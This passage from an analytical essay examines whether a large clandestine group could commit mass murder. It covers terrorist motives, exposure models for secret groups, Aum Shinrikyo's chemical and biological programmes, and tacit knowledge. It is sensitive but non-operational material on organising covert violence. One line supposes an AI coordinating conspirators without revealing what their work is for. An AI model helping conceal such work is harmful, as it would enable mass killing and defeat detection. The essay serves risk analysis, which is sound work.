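Tucker tested the claim about deaths with US State Department figures on international terrorism. Deaths per attack tripled from 0.24 in 1969–1973 to 0.72 in 1976–1980, well before the supposed new era. The figure was almost the same in 1986–1990, at 0.75, and then rose to 0.98 in 1995–1999. When he removed three very large attacks from the last period, it fell to 0.75.

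Removing the largest attacks is a questionable test because the dispute was about those attacks. His review of individual cases is more persuasive. He looked at nine attacks in the 1990s that each injured more than 200 people, his definition of a mass-casualty attack. Groups with a religious motive carried out seven of them, but five of the seven resembled earlier attacks by secular groups in method and results. The Tamil Tigers, a nationalist movement, carried out one of the nine. He concluded that the kind of religion mattered more than whether a group was religious, and that sects cut off from the world were the most likely to want mass death.

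Tucker's article came out in the autumn of 2001, but its figures ended in 1999 and so left out the September attacks, which were what the thesis had led people to expect. By 2006 Jenkins had revised his saying: many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead." He thought that long, brutal conflicts had worn away restraints, that squeamish members had dropped out, and that groups needed higher death tolls to make headlines. But he noted that the most fanatical jihadists still argued over whether killing other Muslims was acceptable and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good.

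Critics continued to reject the "new terrorism" thesis. Martha Crenshaw, a founder of the academic study of terrorism, concluded in *The Debate over 'New' vs. 'Old' Terrorism* (2007) that it was weak both logically and empirically. Interviewed by Moghadam and Rassler (2026) in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, she recalled it as a school that was popular "for a while". She attributed terrorists' choice of methods not only to ideology but also to the technology available and to governments blocking older methods.

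No terrorist attack since 2001 has killed as many people as the September 11 attacks, which is evidence against a general loss of restraint among terrorists. The evidence better fits the more modest claim that some groups now want mass death and most do not. That claim is also the one that matters for a thought experiment about a single group, which requires only one exception.

### Belonging as a motive

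Some writers doubt that terrorists' stated political aims explain much. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* that people become terrorists mainly for friendship and status. Gwern argues against the "strategic model", in which people with a fixed political goal turn to violence after ordinary politics fails and choose the attacks that best serve that goal.

Gwern cites evidence that terrorism rarely works and that terrorists seem not to mind. Of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% achieved their demands. The political scientist Max Abrahms, on whose work Gwern relies heavily, studied 28 well-known campaigns and found none that had achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Abrahms also observed that terrorist organisations turn down generous compromises, fight rivals with identical programmes and carry on after the original grievance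 has gone. This behaviour is easier to explain if members want their group to continue than if they are acting strategically to achieve its stated goals.

The psychologist Ariel Merari and his team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 suicide bombers in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The bombers had not been unusually poor, friendless or suicidal. Recruiters had placed them in cells of three to six people and built up a shared commitment to die. In Colombia, former rebels who had stayed until their groups disbanded listed social needs, a feeling of importance and shared beliefs among their reasons.

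In a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern also concludes from the low death tolls of most attacks that either terrorists are stupid or killing is not what matters most to them. But a low death toll may also reflect poor training, good policing or deliberate restraint, and a person who wants to kill hundreds and fails looks the same in the statistics as one who never wanted to. Failure also doesn't show that the political aims were insincere, since small political parties lose elections for decades and few people conclude that their members never wanted to govern.

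The theory explains groups that did seek mass death less well. Al-Qaida's leaders spent years preparing the September 2001 attacks, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. Both groups offered their members intense comradeship, but their leaders still planned mass murder. Belonging explains why people join and stay better than it explains what their leaders order them to do.

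This makes the thought experiment slightly less far-fetched. An organisation that wanted to commit mass killings would not need to find several thousand people who already shared that aim if it could recruit lonely people and then persuade them. But people who love their group also have a reason to oppose an attack that would destroy the group.

### Reasons for killing everyone

The philosopher Émile Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen had one. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres writes that anyone who meant to cause human extinction would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that they wanted everyone else dead too. This excludes nearly all terrorists. Suicide bombers die for a community that they expect to survive them. Human extinction would also have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aim of uniting Ireland, as Torres notes in a shorter article,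 *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), and Islamic State's aim of ruling the Middle East.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to want the end of humanity or civilisation.

*Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. It appears in extreme versions of most major religions and in some new religious movements. Most believers are content to wait for the end, but a dangerous minority think they must bring it about themselves.

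*Extreme environmentalism*, in this sense, is the view that humanity is a disease of the planet. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front calls humans a "virus" and a "cancer". Others who share this view have more limited aims. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not want everyone to die.

*Strong negative utilitarianism* is the moral theory that people should reduce suffering as far as possible and give no weight to happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this theory seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted the theory as its programme by 2023.

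Many people drawn to such ideas would still want some survivors. Some cathartic utopians expect a chosen few to rebuild the world, and the radical environmental group RISE planned to kill the rest of humanity and repopulate the Earth with its own members. The group in the thought experiment wants to kill as many other people as possible, so it is closer to these examples than to Torres's agent, who wants to kill everyone, including themselves.

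Individuals don't need an ideology to want to kill on a large scale. With about 8 billion people alive, Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private theory. Torres suspects that people with such personal motives are the largest category of potential world-destroyers.

A group is different because its members have to want the same thing. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any of these would lead someone to accept the destruction of the world. That takes a belief system people can teach one another, and few such systems call for extinction. If, purely for illustration, one person in a million wanted everyone dead, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, enough for the hypothetical group. But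 a country of 70 million would have only 70 of them. Most would not know each other, and their reasons would range from religious prophecy to a private grudge.

This argument is convincing if a group's members know what they are working towards, but weaker if only the leaders know.

### AI as a source of grievance

Most research on AI and terrorism is about what violent people could do with the technology. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) argues that AI may also give more people a reason for violence. Some grievances are economic, such as lost jobs and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Some are political, such as anger at the state for failing to regulate AI or for using it for surveillance and war. Others are personal, such as the anger of a family that blames a chatbot for a suicide.

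Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI is unusual because it creates an "accountability gap". A company's software may reject a sick person's claim or make a worker redundant without any identifiable human having made the decision. He thinks people angered by such decisions turn on the people and buildings that visibly represent AI, although the gap might be expected to reduce violence because people mobilise more readily against someone they can name. He also thinks AI is spreading faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, which leaves people feeling that they have no peaceful remedy.

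He cites two incidents from April 2026. A 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, after writing online that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction. Days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note opposing such projects.

Here too, far more people sympathise than act, as Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges. Hundreds of millions of people experience the anxieties he describes, but fewer than a handful are known to have been accused of attacking anyone over them. He therefore presents grievance as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. Sympathy can be widespread. In a poll taken a week after an American health insurance executive was killed in December 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat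 acceptable.

Few of these grievances naturally lead people to want mass death. A worker who has lost a job to software wants the job back, compensation, or perhaps revenge on the company. Someone who attacks an AI developer to prevent human extinction wants humanity to survive. Extremists who already hoped for the collapse of civilisation could recruit from a backlash against AI. But Veilleux-Lepage expects much of the anger to arise outside organised movements, among people with different complaints and no common plan.

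## Why secret groups struggle to grow

People need an organisation to carry out a common plan, and a violent organisation in a country with a functioning government has to hide. Several thousand people could share an aim and still achieve little if they couldn't divide the work, trust one another to do it and keep the police from finding out. All three get harder as a group grows.

### The terrorist's dilemma

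The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* that leaders of a secret group need to control their members, but that control requires communication and records, which can expose the group. A terrorist leader who suspects a member of cheating can't inspect the accounts and dismiss him as safely as a manager in an ordinary firm could. Demanding accounts creates evidence for the police, and a dismissed member may go to the police himself.

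Shapiro treats this as what economists call an agency problem, which arises when one person delegates work to another who has different wishes and is hard to watch. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) describes two resulting trade-offs. Leaders have to balance security against the efficient use of money, since they can prevent waste and theft only by checking up on people, and against control over whom the members attack.

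Shapiro's earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), gives several reasons why even committed terrorists disagree with their leaders. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than their leaders find useful. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, had repeated trouble with units of combat specialists who pushed for attacks when the organisation wanted fewer. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about the political effects of what they do. During the Islamist uprising in Syria around 1980, local cells kept carrying out attacks that the leadership abroad opposed. Isolation makes these disagreements worse, because people cut off from ordinary life can come to value action for its own sake.

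### Theft and disobedience in al-Qaida in Iraq

The papers of al-Qaida in Iraq and its successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, record most of these problems. In a December 2004 announcement, al-Qaida in Iraq named and disowned members who had taken part in "mugging and looting." In 2005 its senior leaders wrote to a cell in Ramadi, telling it to stop killing people who were not spies, soldiers or police. Otherwise, they warned, "people will start fighting us in the streets." They ordered the recipient to meet them in person two days later.

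The group responded by keeping detailed records. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) analyses 109 documents that coalition forces captured in October 2007 near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria. The documents include 44 signed pledges by fighters and 43 reports on personnel, equipment and money. Anyone who received funds had to sign twice, once for the money and once to show how he had spent it. Registers listed fighters by name, with their dates of arrival and, for those who left, why they left and who had given permission. The reports also grew more detailed. One from late 2006 covered about two months and gave expenses in broad categories, while one from early 2007 covered 15 days and listed every payment.

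The leaders knew this was dangerous. In one memo, they acknowledged the security risk of holding information but still demanded weekly reports. Other groups have suffered serious losses because of similar habits. In 1986 French police seized a large collection of papers from the Basque separatist group ETA, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. The next year, French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the organisation.

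Shapiro and Siegel explain the record-keeping with a model in which a leader must choose between two middlemen, one more reliable than the other. An attack can fail through bad luck or because the middleman kept some of the money, and the leader sees only the result. With an endless supply of recruits, the leader could drop anyone who failed. A secret group has few replacements, so it needs a record of past conduct to tell bad luck from cheating, and the record must survive the death or arrest of whoever remembers it. In the model, a leader may also do best by sometimes using the less reliable middleman, because the threat of being passed over makes the more reliable one work harder. This could help explain why terrorist groups keep so many unreliable people.

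The Sinjar papers are not a random sample, and the group that produced them may have kept more paperwork than most. It was also fighting in a war zone and wanted to look honest to local people, so it had a reason to keep strict accounts that a group without a public to answer to wouldn't have. But the same problems are common elsewhere. Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of 32 violent groups, dating back to 1880. Serious agency problems appear in 57 of the memoirs, and 25 mention monitoring that put the group's security at risk. Memoirists are not a random sample either, but most of these looked back on their groups favourably and had little reason to exaggerate the quarrels or dwell on the record-keeping.

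### A simple model of exposure

Suppose each member of a group has the same chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, whether by confessing, by talking carelessly or by getting caught. If the members' chances are independent, a group of n people stays secret for the year with probability

P(secret) = (1 − p)^n

The chance of staying secret falls exponentially as a group grows. If p is 1%, ten people have about a 90% chance of staying secret, 100 people have 37%, and 1,000 people have 0.004%, or about 1 in 23,000.

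| Members | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 5% | 74% |

A tenfold increase in size cancels out a tenfold improvement in loyalty. For a group of 3,000 to have an even chance of staying secret for one year, each member's chance of exposing it that year, p, would have to be about 1 in 4,300. The calculation also understates the risk in one respect, because it counts only members. People who hear about the group and refuse to join could also expose it.

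Loyalty varies from person to person, but this can make little difference to a group's chance of staying secret. Suppose that in a group of 100, 90 members each have a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year and the other ten each have a 9.1% chance. The average is 1%, and the group has a 35% chance of staying secret for the year, compared with 37% if every member had a 1% chance of exposing it. Nearly all the risk comes from the ten less loyal members, so the group would benefit greatly from identifying them, but that requires monitoring that creates evidence.

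The assumption of independence matters much more. Members of one group share leaders, friendships and morale, so they may all be unusually loyal or all be close to quitting. Suppose that half of all groups have a p of 0.1% and the other half have a p of 1.9%. The average is again 1%, but a randomly chosen group of 1,000 has about an 18% chance of staying secret for a year, more than 4,000 times the figure in the table. Almost all of that chance comes from the loyal groups. The simple model is therefore a poor guide to the most disciplined large groups, which would matter most.

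### Estimates from exposed conspiracies

Real values of p are hard to find. The Oxford researcher David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate them in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. His formula for the chance that a secret shared by N people gets out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

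He worked backwards from three secrets that had come out in the United States, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 240,000 |
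| Faulty forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes used the lowest figure to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. To keep the chance of exposure below 5%, no more than 2,531 people can then share a secret for five years, and no more than 1,257 for ten. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but his figures hardly support this. At the same value of p, 1,000 people have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, and the hypothetical group of 3,000 has a 99% chance of keeping one for a year. A group planning an attack may not need longer than that. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed.

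The paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader signing as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The error affected only the results for groups whose membership changes, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed it without altering the main conclusions.

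Grimes's formula also oddly caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret, so any group has at least a 37% chance of staying secret for a year. For 1,000 members and a p of 1%, the formula puts that chance at 37%, while the simple model puts it at 0.004%. The two agree closely when leaks are rare, as they are for 3,000 people at his lowest p. Grimes later applied a version with the same cap to the pandemic in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

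The data are a bigger weakness. The journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the figure of 30,000 for the surveillance programme was the agency's entire workforce, when only hundreds or even tens of people might have known. If 300 people knew, p would be about 1 in 2,400, and the chance that 3,000 people could keep a secret for a year would fall from 99% to 29%. The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, making secrets look harder to keep than they are, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets were outsiders who found out through their work, not conspirators.

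These cases differ from a terrorist group in hiding. Grimes considered only leaks from inside, and nobody was hunting the people in his examples, whereas terrorists face police, informers and tips from the public. Jenkins's figures for foiled jihadist plots in the United States imply a far higher risk of exposure, about two in three per plotter. Many of those plotters were careless amateurs, and someone preparing an attack runs more risk than a member waiting for orders. Even so, a risk of 1% a year seems optimistic for a group preparing to kill.

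### Splitting a group into cells

The exposure model assumes that one leak reveals everything. Compartmentalisation is meant to prevent this by giving each member only the knowledge needed for their task. Dentith similarly argues against Grimes that a conspiracy can look enormous while only a few of the people who work for it know its purpose.

If 3,000 people are split into 600 cells of five, and each leak exposes only one cell, each cell has about a 95% chance of lasting the year when p is 1%. The police would discover about 29 cells. Compartmentalisation can therefore turn near-certain failure of the whole group into the loss of about 5% of cells a year. But the calculation assumes that the cells know nothing useful about each other. If they are to follow one plan, someone has to pass instructions between them, and that person's arrest would reveal more than one cell. Even if the remaining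 cells were untouched, the police would know by then that a large group existed.

Compartmentalisation also causes problems inside the group. People work more slowly when they can't ask one another for help. Mistakes stay hidden because nobody sees enough of the work to notice them, and the leader has even more trouble telling bad luck from theft. These problems led al-Qaida in Iraq to demand reports.

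Most research on how secret groups organise themselves consists of single case studies. *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure* (Kilberg, 2012) classifies the structures of the 246 most prolific terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2007, which together carried out more than 40,000 attacks. Like Shapiro, Kilberg starts from the conflict between security and efficiency. Groups have generally kept a hierarchy despite this conflict. In Shapiro and Siegel's collection, 65 of the 90 memoirs describe at least three levels of authority.

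Secret groups can become less centralised under pressure. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006) describes how al-Qaida became a looser network after it lost its Afghan base and several senior figures. It gives the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people, as an example of what local militants could do without central direction. By its account, a small group organised the attack within eight weeks. But the loss of central control also caused problems, as the letter to the cell in Ramadi illustrates.

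The Provisional IRA is the most awkward case for Shapiro's theory. Marone notes that the group reorganised into cells in the late 1970s and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro answers that the IRA had adopted new organisational methods and that such innovations are rare. Marone finds this answer too brief, and reasonably asks whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro's book suggests. The case shows that a group can sometimes become more secure and efficient without losing much control, but not that it can do so while growing to several thousand members.

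### Do larger groups kill more people?

Larger groups kill more people in total. *The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008), a study of 395 terrorist organisations, found that a group's size, ideology, control of territory and links to other groups predicted how many people it had killed. The group's age, state sponsorship, and the wealth and political system of its home country did not. A companion study, *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), found that larger groups were also more likely to have killed anyone at all.

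*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) seems at first to contradict this. It is the source of the finding, cited in *Danger Zone*, that larger groups attack more often but not more lethally. Clauset and Gleditsch measured group size using experts' estimates of each group's peak membership between 1998 and 2005, in four bands: up to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and over 10,000. They tested how well three features of a group's attacks predicted its band, using the 80 groups that had carried out at least two deadly attacks in those years.

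| Feature of the group's attacks | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Shortest gap between attacks | −0.35 | 0.12 |
| Deaths in the worst attack | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Larger groups attacked more often. After accounting for this, the test showed no clear link between a group's size and the death toll of its worst attack, because the estimated effect was smaller than its margin of error. The test covered only 80 groups, and their sizes were rough estimates, so it could have missed a modest effect.

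Clauset and Gleditsch also followed 910 organisations from one attack to the next, using records from 1968 to 2008. The median gap before the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. Deaths per attack did not rise as groups carried out more attacks. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1.

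Their explanation is that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks alongside the old ones. Each attack takes as long to prepare as before, but more are under way at once. This is plausible, although they had no record of how each group's membership changed. Survival may also account for part of the pattern, since only 23% of the groups carried out more than ten attacks, and those groups may have been quicker from the start. The explanation also leaves out how the state responds.

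Asal and Rethemeyer counted all the deaths a group caused, while Clauset and Gleditsch measured deaths per attack. If a small group carries out five attacks and a large group carries out 50, and each attack kills six people, the large group kills ten times as many people overall but no more per attack. Clauset and Gleditsch themselves reconcile the two results this way.

Neither study separates groups that hide from groups that hold territory. Control of territory was one of Asal and Rethemeyer's predictors, and some of the largest organisations had it, so size probably benefits a clandestine group less than these figures suggest.

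### What numbers buy and what they cost

A larger group carries out more attacks, so it has more chances of an exceptionally deadly one, although even a hundred deadly attacks would be very unlikely to include one on the scale of those in September 2001. A large group can also keep operating after losing dozens of members, unlike a cell of five.

As a group grows, its risk of exposure rises faster than the benefits of size if the members share a secret. If each member has a 1% chance of exposing the secret in a given year, growing from 100 members to 1,000 might allow ten times as many attacks, but it makes the group about 8,500 times less likely to keep the secret for a year. Splitting into cells avoids much of this risk, but it makes one large group behave like many small ones.

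The group in the thought experiment would have some advantages over real ones. According to Marone, Shapiro's trade-offs are harsher when members' aims differ from their leaders', when the group must choose its victims carefully, when members are unsure which attacks help the cause, and when the government puts it under heavy pressure. Members who all wanted as many deaths as possible would need little supervision over whom they killed. But they could still steal, quarrel or lose their nerve, and the government would put the group under very heavy pressure once it knew about them.

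A single plan would also mean that leaders had to control their members again. Members eager to kill would be tempted to act early, and the first cell to do so would alert the police to the rest. If the leaders let every cell attack when it liked, they would have much less to hide and hardly anything to supervise, but the attacks would probably be no deadlier than those of small groups. An attack beyond the reach of a small group would require many people to work on it together, and many of them would know enough to stop it unless an AI could coordinate them without revealing what their work was for.

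## Aum Shinrikyo and other attempts at unconventional weapons

The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo came closest to a real test of the thought experiment, in Japan between 1990 and 1995. It had thousands of members, millions of dollars, trained scientists and a leader who wanted to bring about the end of the world, and the police mostly left it alone. It pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are classed with radiological weapons as unconventional weapons. Its attacks with a nerve agent killed 20 people.

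Much of what outsiders know about these efforts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed and exchanged letters with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned the members closely about the biological ones. The study therefore relies heavily on what convicted men remembered more than a decade later.

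### From yoga school to nerve agent

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it controlled some two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Unconfirmed estimates that include its Russian followers are several times higher.

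Asahara's prophecies changed as the sect grew. At first he taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he said that it was inevitable and that only members would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Members had already committed murder by 1990, but the turn to mass killing seems to have followed the sect's humiliation in that year's parliamentary elections, when it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

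| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1988 | A follower drowns by accident during a ritual, and Asahara has the body disposed of in secret |
| 1989 | Members kill the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son |
| 1990 | Aum loses the elections and begins its biological weapons programme; its first attacks harm nobody |
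| 1992–1993 | Aum revives the programme after a pause and attacks again, with no known human victims |
| 1994 | Aum uses the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto |
| 1995 | Aum uses sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March; police raid its buildings and arrest its leaders |

The two sarin attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Kallenborn and Ackerman give 13 dead for Tokyo, and other counts range from 12 to 14, partly because some of the injured died later. Neither attack killed 100 people, the threshold for a mass-casualty attack. The Oklahoma City bombing, a month after the Tokyo attack, killed far more people with a conventional weapon.

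### Why thousands of members produced so few deaths

Bleek describes an inner circle of roughly a dozen Aum members who personally carried out the murders and the chemical and biological attacks. Ordinary members helped, for example by staffing the weapons facilities, but many of them probably didn't know what the work was for. Aum therefore mainly shows what a dozen willing killers can do with the money and labour of thousands, rather than what 10,000 willing killers can do.

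This division also helps explain how the secret lasted. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, a dozen people would have about a 55% chance of keeping it for five years, while 10,000 people would have almost no chance. The inner circle also had strong reasons to stay silent, since each member had taken part in serious crimes and had seen what happened to a man who tried to leave.

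The same small circle did most of the work, and did it badly. CNAS reports that senior members even drove the trucks themselves, and that they often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. Nobody could safely tell him that a project had failed. One member fell into a vat of a supposedly deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms afterwards. Tests on mice had also found no effect. The sect attacked with the product anyway, and nobody fell ill.

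Closeness to Asahara counted for more than expertise. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had trained as a virologist, but the programme worked with bacteria. Aum had many science graduates, and in an open laboratory Endo could have asked a specialist for help. According to the second edition of the CNAS study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), secrecy kept the programme from using skills it needed, while the hierarchy gave the scientists plenty of money but distorted how they used it.

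Aum also rarely stuck with one idea. Its members were interested in plasma guns and in giant mirrors in space that would reflect the sun's rays. Several visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes. The sect bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. It took up biological weapons again in 1992, apparently on a whim of Asahara's rather than in response to any particular event. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the poor results to unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints from the sect's own ideology, and capricious leadership.

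The police interrupted Aum's weapons programme in the autumn of 1990 without knowing it existed. They arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons facility on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. CNAS calls the police's pursuit of the sect "remarkably lax". In 1993 officers took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

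Danzig and his colleagues found that police pressure disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's work without deterring it, and that the sect rushed its 1995 subway attack because it expected a raid. The haste probably saved lives, since the sect had no time to prepare properly. But the attack might not have happened that day if the leaders had felt safe. When police close in on a group that is ready to attack, they may bring the attack forward as well as weaken it.

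### How close Aum came

Aum can also be seen as a warning because, despite its failings, it made a nerve agent and killed people with it twice. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) appeared in *The Strategist*, a publication of an Australian policy institute, when Japan hanged Asahara and six of his followers that July. It describes the sect as the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully, and as proof that such weapons are within reach of a private group.

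The leaders' persistence worried Danzig most. They failed with biological weapons, returned to them, failed again and moved on to chemical ones, and nothing between 1990 and 1994 persuaded them to give up. One insider thought Aum was only a few years from producing weapons on a large scale. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, because most pursue bizarre ideas that lead nowhere but one may turn out to be "loaded". Bleek adds that Aum's own bungling caused its troubles as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group might bungle less.

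Thousands of people fell ill, which supports this reading. The sect was able to expose a great many people to a lethal substance, so the number of deaths depended on how well it did so. Aum's failures are weaker evidence that a competent group would also fail.

A single improvement would not have been enough for Aum's biological weapons programme to succeed, though. Bleek calls its failure overdetermined, because the sect would probably have failed at each later stage even if it had succeeded at the one before. He also warns against generalising from one very strange case.

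The disagreement is about whether a group could pursue mass murder, as Aum did, without Aum's faults. Some of those faults seem to come with the aim. The isolation and unquestioned leadership that make it easier for a sect to agree on mass murder also make honest research harder. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks that, as a general rule, the states and groups that most want unconventional weapons are the least able to make them because they abuse the norms of professional science. The rule has limits, since al-Qaida's leaders were also fanatical and managed the September 2001 plot competently, although that plot required little research.

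Events since 1995 somewhat favour the sceptics. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, several prominent public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist attack with such a weapon had killed 100 people. But very few groups had made a serious attempt, so the record is stronger evidence that attempts are rare than that they fail.

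### Al-Qaida and Islamic State

The two best-known later programmes belonged to groups with far more experience of killing than Aum. Al-Qaida became interested in biological weapons in the late 1990s, while it was under Taliban protection in Afghanistan. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, explained that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Asahara had heard similar talk, but after his own scientists failed several times, he decided that the Americans were exaggerating the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

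Al-Qaida's effort was small and had produced no known attack by the time the American invasion of 2001 drove the group out of its bases. Islamic State got further, using crude chemical weapons dozens of times in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, mostly in battle. These weapons killed far fewer people than its guns and conventional bombs. Air strikes and raids removed some of the people in charge of the programme, which collapsed as the group lost its territory.

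| | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaida | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hasten the apocalypse | Add one more means of mass killing to several others | Gain a weapon for the battlefield and for spreading fear |
| Resources | Millions of dollars, many properties, trained scientists | A small team with a haven in Afghanistan | Territory with millions of inhabitants, and large revenues |
| Outcome | 20 deaths from a nerve agent, none from biological weapons | No known attack | Dozens of attacks, few deaths |
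| What ended it | Police raids in 1995 | The invasion of Afghanistan | Military defeat |

Islamic State had more people, money and land than Aum but did not do much better, which suggests that these weapons do not mainly require territory that the police cannot reach. Islamic State was at war, and its specialists were working under bombardment. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University who studies biological weapons programmes, thinks that Aum operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do because its surroundings were stable, and that Islamic State lacked that stability. By this reasoning, neglect by the Japanese police helped a weapons programme more than control of a province in a war zone did.

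The two jihadist groups also had less reason to persist. Philip Egert, a specialist in science and technology studies, argues that terrorist organisations weigh a slow project that may never work against a simple attack they can carry out soon and publicise at once. Asahara's fascination with exotic weapons made him a poor judge of that choice. A group that cared only about the number of deaths would face the same choice and might well decide against unconventional weapons.

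### Tacit knowledge

When Danzig presented his study, he explained why Aum's biological programme had done so much worse than its chemical one. He said a trained chemist can largely follow written instructions, but anyone who grows bacteria needs "a hands-on feel" for the work. This is a kind of tacit knowledge, a skill people learn through practice and from others, not from written instructions.

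Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, built a theory around tacit knowledge to explain why weapons programmes succeed or fail. She argued that a programme can collect all the relevant information, hire the relevant experts and still produce nothing. Her 2014 book of the same title compared the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discussed the book at length, and she replied to their criticisms.

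Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. Scientists could put the first kind into words, but only after working in the same room long enough to notice what the written method leaves out. They cannot put the second into words, because it is unconscious or too complex, so a newcomer has to learn it through long collaboration. One much-debated influenza study took ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team, and someone who had only the eight-page published article would lack most of what the team had learned.

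Organisations can also lose knowledge they once had. In the early 2000s the American government tried to reproduce a foam it had once made for the warheads of Trident missiles. Many of the people who had made it had retired, and the work was delayed and its costs rose. Aum suffered a similar loss when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

The state programmes in the book had advantages that no terrorist group could match, but they still disappointed their governments. The United States spent almost three decades on biological weapons and built a complete system for research, production and testing, yet it never produced a weapon that suited its armed forces. The programme had low priority and no single management, and officials repeatedly reorganised it.

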